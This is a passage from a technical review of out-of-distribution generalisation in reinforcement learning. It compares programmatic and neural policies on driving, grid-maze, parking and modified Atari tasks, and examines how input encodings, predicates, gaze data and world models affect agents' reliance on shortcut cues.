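| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

Lap times are in minutes and seconds. After training on Aalborg, the cautious networks beat the program on both new tracks. However, the counts in brackets exclude networks that failed to learn to complete their training track, which were 17 of 30 on G-Track-1 and 11 of 15 on Aalborg. The column for the original reward comes from the 2018 study, so other differences in training may also have contributed to the difference in results.

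The cautious networks still received all 29 sensors. This experiment therefore shows that a network can transfer to new tracks, but it doesn't show whether fewer inputs would help. Training a network on only the program's sensors would have tested that.

The second study, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019), alternated between improving a policy with a neural network and turning the result back into a program. It trained policies on one track and tested them on another, using 20 such pairs. The programs finished the test track in at least half of the training runs on ten pairs, and the networks did so on two. But on eight of the 20 pairs, the network usually couldn't complete even the training track. On the other 12, the programs met the same standard on five pairs and the networks on two. The programs also had a head start, because the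 search began with a slow but safe controller that the researchers had written by hand.

Rajabpour and colleagues use the one experiment on rewards to address both TORCS studies. They conjecture that if the search could make the programs faster on the training tracks, the programs would lose their advantage too. The 2019 results support this only in part. Decision trees from the same method drove faster than the formula-based programs and transferred less well, which fits the conjecture. But the trees also had better median lap times than the network on two training tracks, slightly on one and clearly on the other, and Verma and colleagues report that trees generally transferred better than networks. Speed alone may therefore not explain the whole gap in transfer.

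### Grid puzzles

The third study, *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), provides the evidence about inputs. It used Karel, a small world in which an agent moves through a grid with walls and picks up or puts down markers. Its system, LEAPS, searches for programs with loops and conditions such as "the cell in front is clear". A program can test only the agent's immediate surroundings.

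LEAPS found its programs on grids of 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 cells, and the researchers then tested them on grids of 100 by 100. They compared the programs with a convolutional network that received the whole grid and a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. The recurrent network received the same local information as the programs.

Rajabpour and colleagues also used the local information, but replaced the recurrent network with a small feedforward one and added the agent's last action to its input. Each table cell gives the average return on the small grid, then on the large one. The maximum return is 1.

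| Task | Program | Network, whole grid | Recurrent network, local view | Simple network, local view and last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Escape a maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Add to existing markers | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Collect from four corners | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
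| Collect from every cell | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

The simple network matched or beat the program on the large grid in all five tasks. In a maze, an agent that sees only the neighbouring cells can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works at any size. An agent that sees the whole grid can instead learn responses to particular layouts.

The zeros in the whole-grid column mean that the network failed to learn on the large grids. They don't measure how well a policy from the small grid transfers. A larger grid changes the size of this network's input, so Trivedi and colleagues trained it again from scratch on the large grids.

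The recurrent network had the program's inputs and still failed, so restricting the input was not enough. The last action probably mattered because an agent going up a staircase and one going down can see the same surroundings. A program can keep track of what it is doing by its place in a loop, whereas an ordinary network has no such memory beyond the little that the last action gives it. Rajabpour and colleagues also searched 216 combinations of training settings. Separating these influences would require training the same simple network, with the last action, on the whole grid.

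### Leaving a parking space

The fourth study, *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* (Inala, Bastani and colleagues, 2020), used a different form of policy: state machines, which switch between a few modes when a condition becomes true. To leave a tight parking space, the learned state machine drives forward to the left until it is close to the car in front, backs up to the right until it is close to the car behind, and repeats this until it can get out. A tighter space only requires more repetitions. In the original tests, the state machine succeeded every time in spaces tighter than those in training, while the neural networks did poorly.

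Rajabpour and colleagues tried three neural methods and kept DQN, which worked best. They wrote a reward for it that favours progress towards the exit and heavily penalises unsafe actions. DQN succeeded in 86% of attempts in the training spaces but only 18% in the tighter ones. When they ran the state-machine method themselves, it succeeded in 26% of attempts in the training spaces and 16% in the tighter ones.

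The two kinds of policy have about the same average success in the tighter spaces. But two of the 30 state machines solved all 100 test cases, and none of the 15 networks did. Six networks had solved every training case, so they failed in the tighter spaces because they didn't generalise. This is the only one of the three tasks where programs still had some advantage.

The state machines did much worse here than in the original study. Inala and colleagues trained each method five times and reported the run that did best in training. If only two in 30 runs are perfect, a set of five would include at least one perfect run about 30% of the time. Picking the best run might therefore explain the gap, but a difference between the implementations seems at least as likely.

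### What the policy cannot see

Rajabpour and colleagues attribute much of the programs' success to how few inputs they use. A short rule may test a single variable, while a network usually uses every variable it receives and can pick up accidental correlations. An invented driving task shows how deleting an input can remove a shortcut for both programs and networks.

A car has to brake 50 metres before a bend. It receives the gap $g$ to the bend and the distance $s$ it has driven since the start. On the training track, the bend is always 400 metres from the start, so $g = 400 - s$. The program "brake if $s > 350$" works perfectly there, although it has merely memorised the track. Now take a very small neural network that combines both inputs and brakes when

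$$w\,(50 - g) + (1-w)\,(s - 350) > 0, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1.$$

On the training track, the two brackets are equal, so the network brakes at 350 metres for every $w$. On a new track with the bend at 300 metres, $g = 300 - s$, and the network brakes at $350 - 100w$ metres.

| Policy | Braking point, training track | Braking point, new track |
|---|---|---|
| Program that tests $s$ | 350 | 350, after the bend |
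| Network with $w = 0.5$ | 350 | 300, at the bend |
| Program or network without $s$ | 350 | 250, as intended |

Without $s$, both policies must rely on the gap, and both learn in training to brake when it falls below 50 metres. Neither the program's readability nor its form contributed to the repair. If someone had removed $g$ instead, both policies would still have worked in training but failed on the new track.

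Removing the opponent from the SCoBots' inputs fixed the Pong policy in the same way. OCCAM's masks caused the opposite problem in River Raid by hiding the riverbanks, which the agent needed to see.

Rajabpour and colleagues write that sparse observations "automatically remove distractions". Pong's object list is a counterexample, at least for shortcuts, because a short list doesn't help if the misleading cue is on it. Preferring short programs doesn't solve this either, because even a program limited to one test can use the wrong variable, as one test in INTERPRETER's Pong program did.

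The experiments only partly support the claim that inputs explain the advantage of programs. In Karel, a suitable network with a restricted input closed the gap. In TORCS, changing the reward closed much of it, and in the parking task, part of it remained. For Atari, a program beating a pixel agent is therefore weak evidence for programs unless the program has also been fairly compared with a network given the same selected objects and relations.

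### Tasks that need a growing memory

Rajabpour and colleagues argue that common benchmarks undervalue programs because the tasks do not require what programs do best. Inala and colleagues name two conditions for a policy class to generalise: it must contain a policy that solves the problem in every environment, and the learner must be able to find that policy from limited data. *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, the 2026 version of the reassessment, also includes the first condition. (OOD, or out-of-distribution, refers to test problems unlike those in training.) Removing a misleading input can help a learner find a good policy only if its policy class already contains one.

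An agent that explores a maze and sees only the neighbouring cells may have to remember where it has been. Programs can do this with a stack, a list that returns its newest entry first, or a queue, which returns its oldest first. The memory can grow with the maze, since recording visited cells takes up to 400 yes-or-no entries on a 20-by-20 grid and 10,000 on a 100-by-100 grid. No selection from the agent's current view contains this history. Recurrent networks can in theory perform any computation, but they have trouble learning to use stacks and queues.

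Rajabpour and colleagues therefore built SparseMaze, with corridors two cells wide so that following a wall no longer works reliably. A recurrent network trained with PPO averaged 0.09 on the 20-by-20 grid and 0.11 on the large one. FunSearch, a system that has a language model write and repeatedly improve programs, scored 1.00 on both. After 21 rounds it had produced breadth-first search, which uses a queue to explore all cells one step away, then all cells two steps away, and so on.

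This comparison has the same flaw that the researchers found in earlier work, except that here the program had more information. The program's published code reads the positions of all the walls and the goal, and plans the whole route before the agent moves. The network apparently had only the local view and its last action. Breadth-first search had also very likely appeared many times in the language model's training data. The network failed even on the small mazes, so the result does not show how well a competent neural policy would transfer. Rajabpour and colleagues call it a proof of concept and acknowledge that breadth-first search assumes an agent can jump between distant cells. The result does show that a program can contain a solution for mazes of any size.

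None of the Atari variations in the studies discussed so far clearly needs a stack or a queue. An agent needs only the ball's position and direction to return the ball to a lazy opponent in Pong, and it mostly has to keep moving forward to cross a road of stopped cars. The closest case is the new maze in Ms. Pac-Man, where a search algorithm could plan routes. But the whole maze is on the screen, and the dots disappear when the player eats them, so the screen shows where the player has been. A program that receives OCAtari's object list couldn't run such a search, because the list leaves out the walls. A version in which eaten dots stayed visible but earned nothing would come closer to SparseMaze, since the agent would have to remember which corridors it had cleared.

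## Choosing which relations between objects a policy may use (2025 to 2026)

The unpruned SCoBots of 2024 and the 2025 network with an object list both received the position of every object in Pong, and both relied on the opponent's paddle. Representing the objects therefore doesn't determine which relations between them a policy will use. A person usually made that choice by deleting inputs or writing predicates such as "close by". Researchers have since tried to replace these manual choices with a different coordinate system, a language model, recordings of where people look, or a learned model of how the game works.

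### Absolute and relative coordinates

Object lists normally give absolute coordinates, which count pixels from a fixed corner of the screen. Derstroff and colleagues instead measure every position and velocity from one chosen object, the anchor. In Atari games this is usually the object that the player controls. For an object of type $c_i$ with position $p_i$ and velocity $v_i$, and an anchor $a$, the two encodings are

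$$\text{absolute: } (c_i,\; p_i,\; v_i), \qquad \text{relative: } (c_i,\; p_i - p_a,\; v_i - v_a).$$

The table shows an invented moment in Pong. Each pair gives the horizontal value first, and vertical values are measured from the top of the screen. The anchor is the agent's paddle.

| Object | Absolute position | Absolute velocity | Relative position | Relative velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | (80, 120) | (4, 3) | (−60, 20) | (4, 1) |
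| Opponent | (16, 118) | (0, 2) | (−124, 18) | (0, 0) |
| Own paddle | (140, 100) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

If the whole picture moves down by 10 pixels, every absolute height changes, but the relative values stay the same because a shift $b$ cancels out:

$$(p_i + b) - (p_a + b) = p_i - p_a .$$

An agent with relative input must therefore behave identically in both pictures. It also directly receives the most useful number, which is how far the ball is below its paddle (20 pixels). A network with absolute input has to learn to subtract 100 from 120, and to do the equivalent subtraction for every other paddle position.

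A policy can still use the shortcut. The opponent is 18 pixels below the paddle, so moving towards the opponent's height works about as well as moving towards the ball's. If the opponent stops at height 60, its relative height becomes −40, and a policy that follows it moves up, away from the ball. The encoding also preserves every relation between objects, since subtracting one relative position from another gives the distance between any two.

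### Thirteen games and five seeds

Derstroff and colleagues trained PPO agents with both encodings, using either an ordinary multilayer network or a transformer. The transformer compares each object with all the others and averages the results, so the order and number of objects can vary. They used a pixel agent as the baseline and trained each agent for 40 million frames on each of 13 games, with five random seeds. OCAtari supplied the objects. This design separates the effect of the encoding from that of the network type, which OCCAM's comparison of masks and lists could not do.

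The figures below are interquartile means of the human-normalised scores. The pixel agent reached 0.69.

| Network | Absolute coordinates | Relative coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer network | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Transformer | 0.54 | 1.10 |

Relative coordinates helped both networks, but the transformer's large gain comes mainly from a few games. In Asterix, its average score rose from 10,848 to 213,542. The transformer with absolute coordinates played some games very badly, scoring −11 in Boxing, which makes the improvement look larger. The pixel agent had a higher average score than the relative transformer in eight of the 13 games, although the transformer's overall figure is higher.

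Pong was one of two games in which the transformer did worse with relative coordinates, scoring 13 instead of 18. Derstroff and colleagues suggest that Pong is harder without absolute positions. But the multilayer network scored 18 with the same relative input, so the missing positions can't be the whole reason.

### Which shortcuts disappear

In one test, the researchers shifted the picture within its empty border, which was possible in ten games. Pixel agents lost 88% of their performance, the multilayer network with absolute coordinates lost 44%, and the transformer with absolute coordinates lost 50%. With relative coordinates, the multilayer network lost 5% and the transformer about 1%. Relying on a fixed place on the screen is a shortcut, because shifting the picture doesn't change the task. However, the relative agents could hardly fail this test, because their input was the same before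 and after the shift. Their small losses come from randomness in the games.

The HackAtari variations are more informative. Derstroff and colleagues tested one variation in each of ten games. The table shows six of them, with the shifted version of Pong for comparison. Each cell gives the average score on the original game, then on the altered one.

| Change | Pixels | Multilayer, absolute | Multilayer, relative | Transformer, absolute | Transformer, relative |
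|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, shifted picture | 17 → −19 | 18 → −9 | 18 → 18 | 18 → −15 | 13 → 14 |
| Pong, hidden opponent | 17 → 17 | 18 → −19 | 18 → 18 | 18 → −20 | 13 → 14 |
| Freeway, stopped cars | 32 → 32 | 31 → 0 | 32 → 32 | 31 → 8 | 32 → 32 |
| Boxing, swapped positions | 92 → 91 | 93 → 93 | 91 → 90 | −11 → −11 | 90 → 92 |
| Alien, one egg left | 1,644 → 1,908 | 748 → 60 | 1,658 → 1,741 | 474 → 100 | 1,511 → 1,584 |
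| Frostbite, floes moved | 285 → 46 | 516 → 32 | 288 → 168 | 258 → 118 | 261 → 215 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, second maze | 3,907 → 466 | 2,399 → 128 | 3,643 → 241 | 217 → 413 | 2,449 → 214 |

Relative coordinates seemed to remove the opponent shortcut in Pong. When the opponent disappeared, both networks' performance collapsed with absolute coordinates but not with relative ones. This is surprising, because the opponent's height predicts the ball's just as well in relative coordinates, and the unpruned SCoBots also received distances between objects but still failed this kind of test.

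The way the software represents a missing object might explain the difference. Suppose a policy gives equal weight to the ball and the opponent, and the software enters zeros for the hidden opponent. In absolute coordinates, zero is the top of the screen, so with the ball at 120, the policy aims at 60 and misses. In relative coordinates, a zero entered after the subtraction places the opponent level with the paddle. If the ball is 20 below the paddle, the result is $0.5 \times 20 + 0.5 \times 0 = 10$, so the policy moves towards the ball until it is level with it. It passes the test even though it gives half its weight to the opponent. Against a lazy opponent that has stopped at 60, the same policy would aim at 90 and miss. Derstroff and colleagues did not test the lazy opponent, so it remains open whether their relative agents depend on the opponent.

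The pixel agent's result is also puzzling. It lost nothing when the opponent was hidden, whereas the pixel agents of 2024 fell to the level of random play. The Freeway scores are similarly odd. Three kinds of agent scored 32 with the cars stopped, exactly as in normal traffic, whereas agents that crossed freely between stopped cars in the 2025 study scored about 40. The agents may have kept pausing as they had learned to in normal traffic, or some tests may have run without the edit. These two variations need repeating before anyone relies much on their results.

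In Boxing, an agent doesn't need relative coordinates to handle swapped boxers. The multilayer network with absolute positions kept its full score of 93 after the swap in this study. The 2025 study had made it seem plausible that relative coordinates were needed, because SCoBots coped with the swap and a network with absolute positions did not.

Relative coordinates can't prevent agents from memorising layouts, because an agent can work out the player's position from any stationary object. If an object that always stands at (20, 30) appears at (−60, −10) relative to the player, the player must be at (80, 40). The agent can then follow a memorised route. All agents that played Ms. Pac-Man well lost about nine-tenths of their score in the second maze.

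The overall result obscures this failure because it is an interquartile mean, which discards the worst results. On the HackAtari variations, Derstroff and colleagues report a loss of 4% for the relative transformer and 7% for the pixel agent. An ordinary average over the ten games gives losses of about 12% and 18%.

A last test shuffled the order of the objects in the list. This did not affect the transformers, but the multilayer networks lost 85% to 93% with either encoding, because they had learned to rely on each object having a fixed place in the list.

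### The anchor is also a choice

Relative coordinates require someone to pick a suitable anchor. Derstroff and colleagues tested this choice in Tag, a small game they built in which the agent must catch a moving target among moving distractors. Here the encoding also rotates with the anchor, so the agent's input depends on which way it is facing.

| Anchor for the transformer | Catches in 500 steps |
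|---|---|
| Player | 22.4 |
| Target | 20.7 |
| Stationary landmark | 1.4 |
| Distractor | 0.7 |
| None (absolute coordinates) | 1.8 |

Measuring positions from the landmark keeps the input the same when the whole scene shifts, just as measuring from the player does, but it didn't help the agent learn. The benefit must therefore come from supplying the relation that the decision depends on, here the one between player and target. When positions were measured from the player, an agent trained with five distractors also did equally well with anywhere from zero to ten.

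In their foosball simulation, the researchers chose the ball as the anchor because the agent controls eleven figures on four rods, and none is an obvious centre. The agents trained by playing against themselves for about 6.6 billion steps. Every trained agent of one kind then played every agent of the other kinds, for 50,000 goals per comparison. The transformer with absolute coordinates scored 73 of these goals against the transformer with relative coordinates, and an ordinary network scored 330 against the same opponent.

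The two transformers differ only in their encoding, so the encoding clearly determined whether that network learned the game well. The ordinary network received the positions of the rods' joints instead of an object list, so its defeat could have more than one cause. None of these matches used an altered table, so they provide evidence about how well agents learn but little about which shortcuts they take.

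Derstroff and colleagues acknowledge that they chose each anchor by hand and assumed perfect object extraction. Choosing an anchor takes less work than pruning a list and doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular shortcut beforehand, but it still depends on a person's judgement about what matters in the game.

### Learning what "left of" means

The rule-based agents NUDGE and BlendRL needed a person to define each predicate. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) tries to learn these definitions. It notes that the same phrase means different things in different games. In Kangaroo, being "left of" a ladder is useful only if the player is on the same platform. In Seaquest, a diver can count as "right of" the player at any depth. In Skiing, the relevant position is measured from the midpoint between two flags.

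Their system keeps BlendRL's mix of a neural policy and weighted logical rules, but each predicate has its own learned function, which takes the properties of the objects concerned and returns a value between 0 and 1. A language model first writes a generic version of the predicate. Training then adjusts the learned functions with the usual PPO objective and an additional term that penalises departures from the generic version:

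$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{alignment}} .$$

Suppose a player stands on the bottom floor of Kangaroo at a horizontal position of 40, and a ladder two floors up is at 120. The generic "left of" is true, so a rule that sends the player right whenever it is left of a ladder would send it towards a ladder it can't reach. Training on reward lowers the function's value in this case. If $\lambda$ is too large, the predicate keeps its generic meaning and the agent plays badly. If it is too small, the function may drift towards anything that earns points, so that the name "left of" no longer describes it. Shindo and colleagues therefore change $\lambda$ during training.

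They tested the method on Kangaroo, Seaquest and Skiing. In simplified settings, it matched or beat agents with hand-written predicates. For the full games, they report a trade-off between earning reward and completing the game's larger goals. Maps of the learned predicates show horizontal bands along the platforms in Kangaroo and diagonal regions above the flags in Skiing, where a player has to steer early.

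These results concern learning useful definitions, not ignoring misleading objects. In Pong, GRAIL could learn an excellent definition of "above" and still apply it to the opponent. The design does offer one protection, because a function for "the ball is above my paddle" receives only those two objects. It therefore can't encode the opponent's height, whereas a variable in INSIGHT might. But the neural half of the policy has no such restriction and could still learn the shortcut from the image.

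### Human gaze as a guide

An agent playing ordinary Pong can't tell from reward or from recordings of a person's actions whether it should watch the ball or the opponent. Recordings of where the person was looking could help. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) uses them to weight logical statements about objects. Its method is also called GRAIL but is unrelated to the GRAIL described above.

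The system learns from Atari-HEAD, a collection of human Atari games with eye-tracking data. First, a network learns to estimate from the image how likely each statement is to be true, for example that an enemy is close to the player. OCAtari provides the correct answers during this training. A second network learns to predict where people look. For each object $j$ in a statement, the system adds up the predicted gaze inside the object's bounding box, which gives a share $s_j$. It then combines the shares and multiplies the statement's value $v$ by the result:

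$$s = 1 - \prod_j (1 - s_j), \qquad v_{\text{gaze}} = v \cdot s .$$

Finally, a set of expert-written rules turns the weighted statements into actions, and training adjusts the rules' weights until the system imitates the human player.

A made-up Pong example shows how this could work against the shortcut. Suppose 50% of the gaze falls on the ball, 10% on the player's paddle and 2% on the opponent. Two statements each start with a value of 0.9.

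| Statement | Gaze weight | Value after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| The ball is above my paddle | 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 | 0.50 |
| The opponent is above my paddle | 1 − 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.12 | 0.11 |

The statement about the opponent loses most of its influence, even though nobody has identified the opponent as a problem. But Prabhakar and colleagues used Asterix, Seaquest and Freeway, not Pong. They report that the method learns from relatively few examples and generalises to numbers of objects not seen in training. Adding enemies to the screen is a useful test of rules that apply to any enemy, but it doesn't show whether a policy relies on a misleading cue or the right one.

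Gaze is also an imperfect measure of relevance. A Seaquest player may rarely glance at the oxygen bar, but loses a life when the oxygen runs out. When the trained agent plays, its gaze comes from a network trained on ordinary screens. On a recoloured or rearranged screen, that network may highlight the wrong object before the rules are applied.

### Learning causes and planning with them

A causal model represents which quantities influence which others. In Pong, the opponent follows the ball, but moving the opponent doesn't move the ball unless they touch. Ignoring bounces, the ball's height $b$ and the opponent's height $o$ change roughly as

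$$b_{t+1} = b_t + v_t, \qquad o_{t+1} = o_t + (\text{a limited step towards } b_t).$$

The two heights are almost perfectly correlated, but they play different roles in these equations. With the numbers from the first table, the ball needs 15 steps to travel from 80 to the paddle at 140, and it will arrive at height 120 + 15 × 3 = 165. An agent that aims there does not need the opponent's position.

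Training on prediction also penalises relying on the opponent more than training on reward does. An agent can be a few pixels off without losing points, but a model that predicts the ball's next position from the opponent makes that small error at every step. Minimising prediction error therefore favours using the ball's own motion.

Dillies and colleagues (2025) pursue this idea in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*. Their method, COMET, starts from objects and the game's internal state. It searches for formulas that predict how the objects move, reads off which variables each formula uses, and has a language model label them. They applied it to games including Pong and Freeway. Even with an accurate causal model, an agent that learns from reward can find the shortcut unless it uses the model to choose its inputs or plan its actions.

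*PoE-World*, also from 2025, instead builds its model from many small programs. A language model writes them from a few observations, and each program predicts one aspect of the objects' behaviour. The system multiplies their predictions together, giving more weight to programs that fit the data better. Its developers used the model to plan in Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, a game of rooms, keys and traps, and tested it on altered versions of both games.

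Such a model can still work after a change that breaks a fixed policy. Suppose one program predicts that the opponent follows the ball and another predicts the ball's flight. A lazy opponent makes the first program wrong, but a planner that only has to return the ball doesn't need that program. The error matters only if the agent also plans where to place its shot. If the edit had changed the ball's flight instead, the agent would have had to update its model before planning could help. Schema Networks had a similar advantage in Breakout in 2017.

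*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) separates the two tasks more strictly. A neural network identifies objects in each cell of a grid, and the researchers write the rules for how those objects behave. The rules are in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens next or eventually. Under one rule, the agent moves right if there is no wall in that direction. The network learns from labels for whole episodes, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal, and from the requirement that its outputs be consistent with the rules.

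To plan, the system uses only the first image and simulates the rest. It starts with a weighted mixture of actions for every step, adjusts the weights to make the goal more nearly true, and then picks the action with the largest weight at each step. Some such approximation is necessary because the number of possible plans grows rapidly with the number of steps. With three possible actions, there are more than 14 million plans of 15 steps.

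Andreoni and colleagues tested the system on two grid-world games. In one, an agent has to press a button to open a door while avoiding lava. They then tripled the lava in one version and made the door open and close at every step in another. They report that the system planned more robustly than two baselines, both on the training games and on altered ones. For the changed door, though, the system relies on having its old transition rules replaced with the correct new ones. The Atari agents in the tests described so far receive no such information. The result supports the claim that a good object detector can be reused under new rules, but not the stronger claim that the agent can discover those rules.

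Planning therefore moves the problem of choosing relations from the policy to the model. A fixed policy acts quickly using cues chosen in advance, while a planner can compute new actions for a new situation. Planning takes more computation, however, and errors accumulate over long simulations. Whether a planner avoids shortcuts depends on whether its model has captured the right causes.

### Changing a game's rules in its source code

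HackAtari can alter only what a game stores in memory. *JAXtari* rewrites the original games with their rules in ordinary Python code. To remove the monkeys from Kangaroo, a researcher can replace the function that controls them with one that does nothing. Other changes run after each game step, for example to move or hide an object. The rewritten games also provide object lists directly.

They also run much faster. On a single graphics processor, PPO agents completed 100 million steps in an average of 32 minutes with pixels and 8 minutes with object lists. This speed makes it practical to train several agents for each suspected cue. Earlier studies often lacked the computing time to do so.

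The disadvantage is that the rewritten games differ slightly from the originals in timing and randomness, which is enough to prevent trained policies from transferring directly between the two versions. The developers used both language models and people to check the rules. In Frostbite, a language model flagged code that let the player reverse an ice floe without penalty once the igloo was complete, and people confirmed that the original game does this too. The collection covers 45 games, but some have no variations yet, including River Raid, where hiding the background hurt performance the most in 2025.

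In the main experiments, PPO agents trained on 15 games with three random seeds, using either pixels or object lists. The object-list network matched the pixel network's convolutional layers in size, which makes the comparison fairer than several earlier ones. New sprites or simplified rules made pixel agents fail in several games, even where the way to play stayed the same.

The overall results also include changes to the reward, such as a penalty for punching monkeys. The developers acknowledge that such changes can alter the objective or the best policy, and recommend reporting them separately from simplifications and changes in appearance.

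In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) look more closely at object-based agents on two of these games. Their system, NEXUS, has several neural networks, each trained for one skill, and a separate component that chooses which skill to use. In Seaquest, the skills are fighting enemies, rescuing divers and surfacing. A language model reads the game's manual and drafts a reward for each skill and the rules for choosing between them. People then check and adjust the code.

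One version chooses a skill by fixed rules. It surfaces if oxygen is low or all divers are on board, otherwise fights if an enemy is close, and otherwise rescues a diver if one is available. A second version uses rules to narrow down the skills and a neural network to pick from the rest. A third uses only a neural network to choose. All three versions receive the same objects and train the same skills, and each is run with six random seeds.

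When the researchers removed all threats from Seaquest and Kangaroo, ordinary neural agents with object input either got worse or had already done poorly. The NEXUS version with a neural selector was only moderately robust. Both NEXUS versions with rules improved in Seaquest. In Kangaroo, the version with fixed rules got somewhat worse, while the mixed version remained effective.

This is one of the closest comparisons so far between readable rules and a neural network with the same object information. In Seaquest, the explanation is that once there are no enemies, the condition for fighting is false and the rule-based agent turns to the divers, whereas a neural selector may keep choosing the skill that used to earn points. But the rules also contain knowledge from the manual about what a player should do. The neural selector learned only from the game's reward, so its weaker result could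 come from lacking that knowledge as well as from being a neural network. Training a network to imitate the rules on the original game would help separate these two causes.

The skills are still neural, so the rules can't reveal a shortcut inside one of them. Emunds and colleagues also note that the system doesn't detect by itself when it needs a new skill or rule. They suggest using causal world models, including the work by Dillies and colleagues, to detect this.

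*JAXtari* also makes it easier to apply another remedy, varying the game during training. Its developers propose randomly changing the game's appearance and rules while the agent learns. If Pong's opponent moved randomly in half of the training games, an agent that followed the opponent's paddle would lose points, so it would earn more reward by following the ball. The HackAtari experiments of 2024 suggest that this could work even for pixel agents, since those trained against the lazy opponent beat it by 18 points. The agent would need no object list or readable rules, but someone would first have to think of varying the opponent.
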